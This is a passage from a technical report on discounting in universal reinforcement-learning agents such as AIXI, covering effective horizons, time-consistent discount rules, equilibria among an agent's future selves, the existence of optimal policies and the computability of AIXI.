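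Sequences that fall faster than a geometric one also have a horizon with a fixed upper limit, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes. If each weight is at most λ times the one before, for some λ below 1, then Γ_{t+h} is at most λ^h·Γ_t, so the horizon is never longer than under geometric weights with γ = λ.

A horizon that grows with age requires weights that fall more slowly. The easiest case to calculate is 1/(t(t+1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). Summing these differences from t onwards cancels everything except 1/t, so Γ_t = 1/t. The remaining share after h steps is t/(t+h), which reaches ε at h = (1/ε − 1)t. For ε = 0.05 the horizon is 19t, which is 19 steps at age 1 and 1,900 at age 100. From the fourth step onwards, this agent looks further ahead than the one with γ = 0.95.

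The weights 1/t² behave almost identically, with a horizon of 1,891 steps at age 100. For weights t^{−β} with β above 1, replacing the sum by an integral gives Γ_t ≈ t^{1−β}/(β − 1), so the horizon is about (ε^{−1/(β−1)} − 1)t, again proportional to age.

Leike also lists a sequence between the geometric and power cases, e^{−√t}/√t. Here Γ_t ≈ 2e^{−√t}, so the remaining share is ε once √(t+h) exceeds √t by ln(1/ε). Squaring gives h ≈ 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)². Leike's table omits the factor 2. With ε = 0.05, the horizon at age 100 is about 69 steps, and it grows with the square root of age.

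The power β has to exceed 1 because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The weights 1/(t ln² t), starting from t = 2, fall only slightly faster than 1/t but have a finite sum, with Γ_t ≈ 1/ln t. The share of Γ_t that lies at least h steps ahead is about ln t/ln(t+h), which falls to 0.05 only when t + h = t^20. At age 100, that is about 10^40 steps ahead.

The table lists these results and adds Hutter's universal discount, 2^{−K(t)}. The last two columns use ε = 0.05.

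| Weights γ_t | Remaining weight Γ_t | Horizon H_t(ε) | At age 100 | At age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to lifetime m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) | 18,906 if m = 20,000 | 9,501 if m = 20,000 |
| γ^t | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln ε/ln γ | 59 if γ = 0.95 | 59 if γ = 0.95 |
| e^{−√t}/√t | ≈ 2e^{−√t} | ≈ 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² | about 69 | about 608 |
| t^{−β}, β > 1 | ≈ t^{1−β}/(β − 1) | ≈ (ε^{−1/(β−1)} − 1)t | about 350 if β = 3 | about 35,000 if β = 3 |
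| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | (1/ε − 1)t | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | ≈ 1/ln t | ≈ t^{1/ε} − t | about 10^40 | about 10^80 |
| 2^{−K(t)} | at most 1, not computable | no computable upper bound | – | – |

### Is a constant horizon long enough?

Geometric discounting makes sense if an agent has a probability γ of surviving each step, because γ^t is then the chance that it is still running at step t. Hutter accepted this in 2003. His objection, which Legg and Hutter repeat, is that geometric discounting gives a constant horizon, and every constant horizon is too short for some task.

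To see why, suppose that at time t the agent has a one-time choice between earning 0.5 on every step from now on and earning nothing for n steps, then 1 on every step after that. The delayed option has a value of Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t, so the agent accepts it if this ratio exceeds ½. Under geometric discounting the ratio is γ^n, whatever the agent's age. With γ = 0.95, the agent accepts a delay of 13 steps (value 0.513) but refuses one of 14 (value 0.488), even though the higher reward would last forever. A higher γ can raise this limit but not remove it, because γ^n eventually falls below ½ for any γ below 1.

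The agent is right to refuse given its own discount weights, so the objection is to the weights. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that covers every task. In their view, geometric discounting leaves open how to weigh near rewards against distant ones, because someone must still choose the discount parameter.

Hutter expected letting γ approach 1 to cause the same trouble as ever longer lifetimes. Raising γ as the agent ages doesn't work either, because the agent would then revise its own plans. Power weights lengthen the horizon without this side effect, so *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) considers them an effective way for an agent to discount.

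With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the value of accepting is t/(t+n), so the agent accepts any delay shorter than its age. It takes the 14-step offer from age 15 and a 1,000-step offer from age 1,001. The length of a step also doesn't affect how far ahead this agent looks in real time. An agent with γ = 0.95 looks about a minute ahead if a step lasts a second and about two months ahead if a step lasts a day, but under 1/(t(t+1)), an agent that has run for 100 days looks 1,900 days ahead in either case.

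The ratio of foresight to age remains fixed. For ε = 0.05 it is about 3.5 with β = 3, 19 with β = 2 and 399 with β = 1.5, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. Hutter found a ratio of about 1 plausible for people, who at age k rarely plan for more than the next k years. He also pointed out that any ratio very different from 1 would be another arbitrary number that needs justification. The weights 1/(t(t+1)) give a ratio of exactly 1 at ε = ½.

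### Hutter's universal discount

In 2003, Hutter preferred to give step t the weight 2^{−K(t)}, where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t. The weights have a finite sum because K is based on a code in which no program is the beginning of another. If you toss a coin forever and read the results as bits, the chance that they begin with a given program of ℓ bits is 2^{−ℓ}. They cannot begin with two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses to show that the sum of 2^{−K(t)} over all t is at most 1.

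For most t, the weight 2^{−K(t)} is at most 1/t, and it is never smaller than a constant times 1/(t log² t). But at some steps it is far larger than 1/t. For example, the number 2^(2^16) is huge but has a very short description, so a reward at that step keeps a noticeable weight.

These exceptions make the horizon outgrow every computable function. Suppose, to the contrary, that some computable function f satisfied H_t(0.05) ≤ f(t) at every age. Start at t_1 = 1 and let t_{n+1} = t_n + f(t_n). Each jump leaves at most 5% of the weight that remained before it, so

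Γ_{t_n} ≤ 0.05^{n−1}.

A program can calculate t_n from n, so counting bits as for the environments ν_k gives step t_n a weight of at least 2^{−c}/n² for some constant c. For large n this is more than 0.05^{n−1}, which is impossible because one step can't weigh more than all the remaining steps together. A computable f also cannot bound the horizon from some age onwards, because changing f at finitely many ages would then make it a bound at every age.

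*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) shows that any computable sequence with a finite sum keeps at most a constant times as much weight for the distant future as 2^{−K(t)} does.

Hutter favoured the universal discount because it can imitate all other computable discounts. Suppose the only rule is that the reward at step t, with its weight already included, must not exceed 2^{−K(t)}. Whoever sets the rewards can then keep them below c·γ_t, for any computable discount sequence γ_t and a small enough constant c, and the agent will behave as if it used that sequence. By contrast, making an agent with geometric weights care about step 10,000 as much as step 1 would require rewards far above any fixed limit.

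These weights have drawbacks, though. Nobody can compute them exactly, and many of Lattimore and Hutter's theorems hold only for computable discount sequences, which include all the well-known ones. The weights are also uneven. The agent would care much more about a reward at step 1,000,000,000,000 than about the same reward at most of the steps shortly before it, just because the round number has a shorter description. And since K depends on the reference machine, using these weights replaces an arbitrary choice of discount rate with an arbitrary choice of machine. Hutter himself recommended 1/t² in his 2006 paper.

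### When average and discounted value agree

The 2006 paper also examines how much the choice matters in the long run by comparing two ways to score a fixed stream of rewards between 0 and 1. The average value U_m = (r_1 + … + r_m)/m covers all rewards up to step m, while the discounted value V_t covers only those from step t onward. Hutter proved that if the weights never increase, and if U_m and V_t both have limits, these limits are equal. The theorem makes no other assumptions about the rewards or the environment that produces them.

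Whether a limit for the average guarantees the same limit for the discounted value, or the reverse, depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon with Γ_t/γ_t, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every future step weighed as much as the current one. If this number grows at least in proportion to t, a limit for the average guarantees the same limit for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to t, a limit for the discounted value guarantees the same limit for the average. Power weights meet both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does. Geometric weights meet only the second condition, and the weights 1/(t ln² t) meet only the first.

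To see why a long horizon helps, let d_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1}, the drop in weight after step j. Each weight is the sum of all the later drops, so V_t can be rewritten in terms of averages:

V_t = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{j≥t} d_j · [j·U_j − (t − 1)·U_{t−1}].

If all the averages from some time onwards lie within η of a number α, this formula implies that V_t is within (1 + 2tγ_t/Γ_t)·η of α. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), tγ_t/Γ_t is t/(t+1), so the error is below 3η and goes to zero as η does. With γ = 0.95, tγ_t/Γ_t is 0.05t, so the bound grows with t and doesn't guarantee that V_t stays close to α.

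A stream of 1 one, 2 zeros, 3 ones, 4 zeros and so on shows the failure. Its average tends to ½, because each run is short compared with everything before it. But with γ = 0.95, V_t is above 0.99 at the start of a run of 101 ones and below 0.01 at the start of a run of 100 zeros. The horizon of 59 steps fits inside a single run, so V_t swings between values near 0 and 1 forever. With the discount 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon at the start of the run of 100 zeros is about 94,000 steps and covers about 345 runs, and V_t tends to ½.

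In Hutter's stream of runs that double in length, by contrast, the average reward never converges. The discounted value V_t still tends to ½ under the discount 1/(t ln² t), because that discount's horizon grows faster than the runs.

The theorem applies to a fixed stream, so it doesn't imply that agents with different discount sequences will do equally well. The agent with γ = 0.95 refuses the 14-step offer made at age 100 and earns 0.5 forever, so both of its limits are 0.5. The agent with weights 1/(t(t+1)) accepts the offer, and both of its limits are 1.

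Hutter's theorem also depends on the weights never increasing. If every odd step had weight 0, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … would have a discounted value of 0 at all times and an average of ½. The universal discount violates this condition because its weight rises at every number with an unusually short description, so the theorem does not apply to the sequence Hutter had favoured three years earlier.

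## Which discount rules make an agent abandon its own plans?

An agent with a moving window of two steps can put off a reward forever, and an agent whose γ rises with age revises its own plans. An agent with power weights also grows more patient with age, but it keeps to its plans. Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition a discount rule must meet for an agent to keep to its plans.

The analysis starts from the standard model in economics, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. In this model, the weight on a reward depends only on the delay until it arrives. The agent always measures that delay from the current step, so the weight it gives to a particular date changes as the date approaches.

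### A change of mind under hyperbolic weights

In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting gives a reward that is n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + n). Economists often use it to explain why people reverse their choices. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

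Suppose an agent with these weights must choose at step 10 between an immediate reward of 0.6 and a reward of 1 at step 13. The table shows how the agent values the two options as the choice approaches.

| Current step | 0.6 at step 10 | 1 at step 13 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6/10 = 0.060 | 1/13 = 0.077 | wait |
| 6 | 0.6/5 = 0.120 | 1/8 = 0.125 | wait |
| 7 | 0.6/4 = 0.150 | 1/7 = 0.143 | take 0.6 |
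| 10 | 0.6/1 = 0.600 | 1/4 = 0.250 | take 0.6 |

For six steps the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 7 it changes its plan, although it has learned nothing new, and at step 10 it takes the smaller reward.

An agent with γ = 0.95 would wait, because at every age it gives step 13 a weight 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 times that of step 10, which is more than 0.6. The hyperbolic agent would also wait if it kept the weights it had at step 1. Step t would then have the weight 1/t at every age, so the agent would always compare 0.060 with 0.077.

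### The condition for time consistency

Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a separate list of weights for each age k, called the discount vector d^k. Its entry d^k_t is the weight that the agent, at age k, puts on the reward r_t at step t. The value of the future at age k is the expected sum of d^k_t·r_t over all t from k onwards. In Samuelson's model, d^k_t depends only on the delay t − k. With an ordinary discount sequence γ_1, γ_2, …, d^k_t = γ_t at every age.

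A discount rule is time-consistent if, in every environment, the vectors of any two ages agree on which policies are best from the later age onwards. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds if and only if, for each age k, there is a number α_k > 0 such that

d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

The proof is short in one direction. If the condition holds, moving from age 1 to age k multiplies the value of every future by α_k, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

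For the other direction, suppose the condition fails at some age k. If some step t has positive weight in only one of d^1 and d^k, consider an environment that offers a choice between a reward of 1 at step t and nothing. The agent strictly prefers the reward at one age and is indifferent at the other. If the same steps have positive weight in both vectors, there must be two such steps t₁ < t₂ for which the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between the vectors. Choose a number r between the two ratios, and let the agent choose at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. It prefers to wait when the ratio exceeds r, so its preferences at ages 1 and k are opposite. (If r is above 1, divide both rewards by r to keep them in the interval.) In the hyperbolic example, the ratio is 10/13, or about 0.77, at age 1 and 0.25 at age 10, and the reward of 0.6 lies between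 them.

The theorem also implies that the only consistent delay-based weights are geometric. If w(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away, the condition for ages 1 and 2 requires w(n) = α_2·w(n + 1) for every n, so each weight is γ = 1/α_2 times the one before. The economist Robert Strotz had proved the equivalent result for continuous time in 1955.

| Rule | Weight at age k on the reward at step t ≥ k | Time-consistent? |
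|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Geometric | γ^t | yes |
| Power | t^{−β} | yes |
| Universal discount | 2^{−K(t)} | yes |
| Moving window of h steps | 1 if t − k < h, otherwise 0 | no |
| Deadline at twice the agent's age | 1 if t ≤ 2k, otherwise 0 | no |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no |
| Geometric with a factor that depends on age | (γ_k)^{t−k} | only if γ_k is constant |

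Power weights are consistent because each weight is tied to a fixed time step, even though the agent becomes more patient with age. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), a reward three steps away counts for 10% of an immediate one at age 1 and for 94% at age 100. The agent would therefore choose an immediate reward of 0.6 over a reward of 1 three steps later at age 1, but would wait for the larger reward at age 100. At age 1 it already plans to wait at age 100, so it never has to revise its plans.

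A "no" in the table means only that the agent abandons its plan in at least one environment. The deadline at twice the agent's age is inconsistent, but it worked well under Hutter's holiday rule.

### How much a small inconsistency costs

Computers round numbers, and planners ignore rewards beyond some depth, so practical agents rarely meet the condition exactly. Lattimore and Hutter bounded the resulting loss. Let Δ_k be the sum of |d^k_t − d^{k+1}_t| over all t > k, which measures how far the weights shift between ages k and k + 1. Judged by its weights at age 1, an agent that always follows its current preferences loses at most Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{n−1} + ε, where n is the first step from which no policy has an expected further value above ε.

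If a planner uses the weights 1/(t(t+1)) but looks only N steps ahead, each move of its window brings in one small weight, and its total loss is at most about 1/(2N). For N = 100 that is 0.005, on a scale where the largest possible value is about 1. If the window instead covers two equally weighted steps, each move brings in a weight of 1, and the bound is as large as the most the agent could earn. The bound can't be improved much in general, because Lattimore and Hutter constructed cases in which the loss nearly reaches it.

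### What an agent should do if it knows it will change its mind

An agent that foresees its own reversal can try to prevent it. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing that the evening will be harder. Similarly, at step 1 the hyperbolic agent values waiting for the larger reward at 0.077 and the smaller reward it will actually take at 0.060, so it would give up as much as 0.017 of immediate reward to have the smaller option removed.

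Without such a device, the agent can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each self chooses one action and judges the outcome by its own discount vector. In an example from the paper, the agent at age 1 gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. At age 2, it gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or it can take 1 at step 1 and then choose between 3 followed by nothing and 1 followed by 3.

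At age 1 the best plan is to take 1, then 1, then 3, which is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. At age 2, however, the agent values 3 followed by nothing at 9 and 1 followed by 3 at only 6, so it would abandon the plan. The result, judged at age 1, would be worth 2 + 3 = 5. An agent that sees this coming takes the 4 immediately, which is worth 8. (Dividing all the rewards by 4 would bring them into [0, 1] without changing the choices.)

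This reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium policy, under which no self can gain, after any history, by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, the rewards lie in [0, 1] and each discount vector is summable. It also exists for discount vectors that are not summable if the environment's later rewards shrink fast enough.

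An endless game has no last choice to work backwards from, so for each n the proof sets all rewards after step n to zero and solves that game backwards. Since only finitely many histories of each length can occur, infinitely many of the resulting policies agree on the first action, infinitely many of those agree on the second, and so on. These shared actions form the equilibrium policy. A similar limit failed for Hutter's immortal agent, but here the distant future has little weight, so a policy that is right for a long game is nearly right for the endless one.

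There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the earlier agent with a two-step window can stop at step t for a reward of t/(t + 1), which grows as it waits. The game among its selves has one equilibrium in which the agent would stop at any odd step and another in which it would stop at any even step. The first self would prefer the even rule, which gives it ⅔ one step later, to the odd rule, which gives it ½ immediately. But both rules satisfy the definition of equilibrium, so the definition doesn't determine which one the players follow. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

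Equilibria can also be hard to find. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, studied agents that face finitely many states and whose geometric discount factor changes with age. They showed how to construct an equilibrium if the factor converges to a number outside a finite set of exceptions. But they proved that no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some equilibrium begins with a given action, even if the factor changes only once, dropping to zero after a given step. With a constant factor, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

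Lattimore and Hutter's policies can use the whole history. If a policy can use only the current state, there may be no equilibrium without random choices, but *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a randomised one generally exists. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) extended this existence result to infinitely many states and to unbounded rewards whose expected growth is limited, with policies that can also depend on time. Their algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium converges when discounting is strong, but it can end up alternating between two policies forever when discounting is weak.

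### The 2017 experiments

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, 2017) tested several discount rules on an agent that already knows its environment, so learning errors could not affect the result. At each step the agent can take a reward of 4 or continue along a chain that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 sends it back to the start of the chain. The planner, ρUCT, estimates action values by sampling possible futures. It looked 10 steps ahead with 10,000 samples per decision, except with power weights, where it looked 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples. Each run lasted 200 steps.

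| Discount rule | Behaviour | Total reward | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ ≤ 0.4 | always takes the 4 | 792 | none |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | not reported | none |
| Geometric, γ ≥ 0.6 | always completes the chain | 33,000 | none |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always takes the 4 but plans to start the chain next | 792 | at all 200 steps |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then mixes, then always completes the chain | 15,412 | none |

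At κ = 1.8 the hyperbolic agent procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then follow the chain to the reward of 1,000. It was consistent at the other values of κ, from 1 to 3. With power weights, the agent became more far-sighted as it aged, as the growing horizon would suggest.

But the settings that produced these behaviours don't match the published formulas. A larger κ means steeper discounting, yet Lamont and colleagues report short-sighted behaviour below 1.8 and far-sighted behaviour above it. At κ = 1.8, starting the chain at once is worth about 1,000/10 = 100, while taking the reward of 4 first and then starting is worth about 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 89. An exact planner with a ten-step horizon would procrastinate only if κ were above about 8. With the power weights, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 even at step 1, so an exact planner would follow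 the chain from the beginning. The sampling planner or its code must therefore have caused part of the results. The runs illustrate procrastination and growing patience, but they are weak evidence that these weights produce them.

### General discounting in distributional reinforcement learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of an agent's total reward instead of only its average, so the agent can avoid risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extends it to general discount sequences. The method fixes the discount weights at the start of the episode and lets the policy depend on the time step. Every later self therefore has the same weights as the first, and Lattimore and Hutter's condition holds. The agent also keeps a running total of the discounted rewards it has collected, because the risk it should accept may depend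 on that total.

For a known, finite number of steps, working backwards from the last step provably gives an optimal policy for a broad class of attitudes to risk. For endless tasks, the discount weights must have a finite sum, and the method is approximate because the agent ignores risk and discounts geometrically after some step T. If rewards lie in [0, 1] and the agent has an exponential utility function with risk aversion b, the loss from this switch is at most b·Γ_T²/8, where Γ_T is the discount weight remaining after step T. With b = 1 and Γ_T = 0.1, that is about 0.001.

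In one of their tests, an investor can buy an early goal or save for a later one that is twice as valuable. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral investor bought the early goal in 44% of runs with hyperbolic weights (κ = 0.05) and in 28% with geometric weights (γ = 0.99). The investor's weights are fixed, so its preferences never reverse, although Moghimi and colleagues describe the result as a preference reversal that geometric discounting can't capture. Geometric weights with γ ≈ 0.977 would lead to the same choices as the hyperbolic ones, because rewards come only at periods 15 and 30 and both rules give the later date 0.7 times the weight of the earlier one.

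Moghimi and colleagues ran their larger test on 50 Atari video games. Their agent approximated hyperbolic weights with a mixture of ten geometric sequences, an idea from earlier work by William Fedus and colleagues. The earlier work used the same mixture at every step, which in effect restarts the hyperbolic discounting each time. Moghimi and colleagues instead update the mixture as the game proceeds, so the weights stay attached to dates. Their agent scored higher than the inconsistent version in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%. When the inconsistent agent also received the time step as an input, the consistent agent still scored higher in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8%.

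Time consistency may not explain all of the remaining gain. As a game goes on, the updated mixture gives more weight to the geometric sequences with the largest γ, so the consistent agent also becomes more far-sighted. That alone could raise a score that counts late rewards in full. An agent that used only the largest γ lost to the consistent agent in 36 games, which is evidence against this explanation, but the largest-γ agent did not receive the time step.

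## When does an optimal policy exist, and can it be computed?

With time-consistent discount weights, an agent's optimal policy stays optimal over time. But there may be no optimal policy, only an endless series of better ones, and even if an optimal policy exists, it may not be computable. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, every reward lies in [0, 1] and the discount weights have a finite sum.

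### The existence proof

No policy's value exceeds 1, so the values have a least upper bound, V*. There are policies with values arbitrarily close to V*, and the proof shows in three steps that at least one policy reaches it.

1. Define the distance between two policies as e^{−T}, where T is the first step at which they can act differently. Two policies are close if they agree for a long time.
2. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach V*. With two actions and two percepts there are only 2 ways to act at the first step, 8 over two steps and 128 over three. As in the proof that equilibrium policies exist, the choices that infinitely many policies share, step after step, therefore define a policy π, and the sequence contains policies arbitrarily close to π.
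3. By the Approximation Lemma, a policy that agrees with π for h steps has a value within Γ_{1+h}/Γ_1 of π's value. This share shrinks to zero as h grows, so the values of the policies that approach π also approach π's value. They approach V* as well, so π has value V*.

Finitely many actions and percepts make the space of policies compact, and bounded rewards with summable weights make value a continuous function on that space. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists. An optimal policy need not act at random, because a random choice between actions is worth an average of their values, which is no higher than the best of them.

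The proof also covers weights without a finite sum, if the environment's rewards fade quickly enough. The expected reward after step t, maximized over all policies, must shrink to zero as t grows. Without such a condition, there may not even be a nearly optimal policy. Suppose an agent can wait n steps and then earn 1 on each of the next n steps, for any n it chooses. Its undiscounted total is n, which has no upper limit, so for any policy and any margin, some other policy does better by at least that margin.

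### An environment with no best policy

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the total reward is bounded but no policy is optimal. The agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 at every step. Its only reward is 1 − 1/t, received at the step t when it first takes action 1. Without discounting, the agent earns 0.9 if it first takes action 1 at step 10 and 0.99 if it waits until step 100. Waiting one more step is therefore always better, but an agent that waits forever earns 0.

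The proof breaks down at its third step. As T grows, the policy "wait until step T" approaches the policy "wait forever" and its value approaches 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. Hutter's immortal agent fails for the same reason.

With any summable weights, the example has an optimal policy, because the weights shrink to zero and a sufficiently late reward is worth less than an early one. The best step to act depends on the weights. With weights 2^{−t}, acting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.047, so the agent should act at step 2.

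| Weights | Best step for the first use of action 1 |
|---|---|
| No discounting | none |
| Lifetime m | m |
| 2^{−t} | 2 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 2 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 5 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10 and 11, exactly equal |

This environment is computable and its total reward never exceeds 1, so it belongs to the class E that Legg and Hutter use for their intelligence measure. The cap on total reward keeps every score finite, but a policy that achieves the highest value is guaranteed to exist only if the rewards also fade in the way Lattimore and Hutter require.

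### Goals other than a sum of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter extend the existence result to utility functions over whole histories. They call such a function continuous if, along every infinite history, the first n steps determine the utility more and more precisely as n grows. A discounted sum of rewards in [0, 1] is continuous, because after n steps the rest of the history can change it by at most Γ_{n+1}. The utility in the example above is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final utility may still be 0 or close to 1.

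Wyeth and Hutter show, by the same kind of compactness argument, that an optimal policy exists for every continuous, non-negative utility function. The result covers agents that receive no reward, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which look for surprising observations. It does not cover unbounded utility functions, because with finitely many actions and percepts every continuous utility function is bounded. De Blanc's theorems therefore do not apply to such functions.

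Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Long-run average reward is not continuous, yet under Hutter's holiday rule some policies reach the highest possible average.

### Three levels of computability

A function is computable if some program always stops with the right answer or, when the answer is a real number, with as many correct digits as the user requests. It is limit computable if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program ever stops, is limit computable but not computable. A program can print "no" while it runs the given program, and change its answer to "yes" if that program stops.

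Questions one level higher, such as whether a given program stops on every possible input, are limit computable only with an oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that immediately answers any halting question. With it, you can check the inputs one at a time, answering "yes" until you find one on which the program never stops, and "no" from then on. Without it, no program's answers settle on the right one in every case.

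These are the first three levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that a theory of a perfect agent should not go above the second level, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher. It also works out where AIXI falls in the hierarchy, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) extends those results. The table gives the results for exactly optimal policies and for ε-optimal policies, whose value is always less than ε below the best possible. A semicomputable environment, such as the universal mixture ξ, is one whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, though it may be impossible to compute how close each approximation is.

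| Planning in | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| A known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| A known semicomputable environment | level 3. In some environments, at least as hard as deciding whether a program stops on every input | limit computable. In some environments, at least as hard as the halting problem |
| The mixture ξ (AIXI) | level 3. Not computable on any reference machine. On some machines, at least as hard as the halting problem | limit computable. On some machines, at least as hard as the halting problem |

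### Why ties are the obstacle

In a known computable environment, an agent can calculate the value of each action to any precision, because it can ignore everything beyond the effective horizon H_t(ε/2) and check the finitely many sequences of actions and percepts that remain. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this horizon is 72 steps, and with two actions and two percepts there are about 2 × 10^43 sequences of that length. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon at age 100 is 3,900 steps for the same ε. A longer horizon requires far more computation, but the policy remains computable.

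Choosing an exactly optimal action is harder, because two actions may have the same value. In Wyeth and Hutter's environment with γ = 0.99, an agent at step 10 can earn 0.9 now or 10/11 one step later, which after discounting is also worth 0.99 · 10/11 = 0.9. Algebra proves this tie, but a general algorithm can only compare the values digit by digit. If one value is larger, the algorithm can eventually confirm it, but it can never confirm that they are equal, because they may still differ in a later digit.

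For a known computable environment, a limit computation handles possible ties between two actions. It chooses action 0 by default and switches to action 1 only if the computed digits of their values show that action 1 is better. The choice changes at most once.

In the mixture ξ, the values themselves are only limit computable. An action can have a much higher estimated value after a billion steps of calculation and still turn out worse, because a program that has not yet produced its output will change the estimate. No ordinary calculation can confirm that two actions have equal values or that their values differ, so Leike and Hutter's upper bound for the exact policy rises to level 3.

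The estimates converge, so from some point onwards the action with the highest estimate is always optimal. If several actions tie for best, however, the highest estimate may switch between them forever, in which case the output never settles on a single policy. Hutter's 2003 claim that an algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's action is therefore correct except when there is a tie.

The proof of the lower bound for semicomputable environments depends on how the agent breaks ties. In it, the agent's observations specify a program. Action β brings a reward of 1 forever, and action α does the same if the program halts on every input but brings less otherwise. An agent that prefers α in a tie must therefore find out whether the program halts on every input, while one that prefers β can take β every time without any calculation.

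For any lifetime m, Leike constructs a reference machine on which all policies tie as optimal. When the agent has two actions, each program on this machine begins with m − 1 extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at step k if the k-th bit is 1. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so both actions always lead to the same mixture of futures. The result no longer holds if the lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

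### Accepting a small loss

An agent that tolerates a loss of ε can estimate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. That action is at most ε worse than the best one, so the agent doesn't need to detect ties. This makes the choice computable for a known computable environment and limit computable for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's proof applies the same tolerance at every step, which leaves a gap because small losses can add up. Suppose an agent can press a button to receive a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and each step of delay reduces the value by 1%. If the agent accepts any action within 0.02 of the best, it may wait at every step and receive nothing. Shrinking the tolerance so that the agent loses at most ε/2^k at step k closes the gap, because the losses then total at most ε. The policy remains at the same level of computability. Leike and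 Hutter point out that ε may also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, in which case the agent's value approaches the best possible.

They require the loss to stay below ε after every history, not just at the start. A policy that forfeits all reward after a history with probability 1% loses at most 0.01 when judged at the start, but it loses all remaining reward if that history occurs.

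*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes ties in a different way. It considers only computations that halt and uses random real numbers in the mixture weights. With probability 1, no two actions then have the same value, and the best action is computable.

### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI's exact policy is not computable on any reference machine. Suppose some program did compute it. A computable environment μ could then run that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. In μ, AIXI always receives 0. It learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the value it expects falls towards 0.

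But μ is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. It has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below w. If μ is the true environment, a different action has value 1, so the expected value of trying one is at least w. Once AIXI expects less than w from its own policy, it does better by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

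Even an ε-optimal version of AIXI can be incomputable. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that gives half the weight to one special environment and an eighth to the ordinary mixture. In the special environment, after observations that encode a number n, action α gives a reward of ½ forever. Action β runs the n-th program and gives a reward of 1 forever if that program halts. If it never halts, no further percept arrives. The values of the two actions always differ by at least ⅛, so an agent that falls less than 1/9 short of the optimal value must choose β exactly when the program halts, which would require solving the halting problem.

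This second result cannot hold for every machine if we judge a policy only on the histories it produces. Leike and Hutter designed machines that punish any departure from a chosen computable policy, and on those machines that policy can be within ε of the best.

Both papers' abstracts say that AIXI is not limit computable, but their theorems prove this only for an older definition of value with endless discounting and on a specially built machine. For value as defined in this report, they prove that AIXI is not computable, which leaves open whether its exact policy is limit computable. The policy would be limit computable if ties occurred after only finitely many histories, because a program could store AIXI's choices for those histories in a list.

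### Lifetime, discounting and the definition of value

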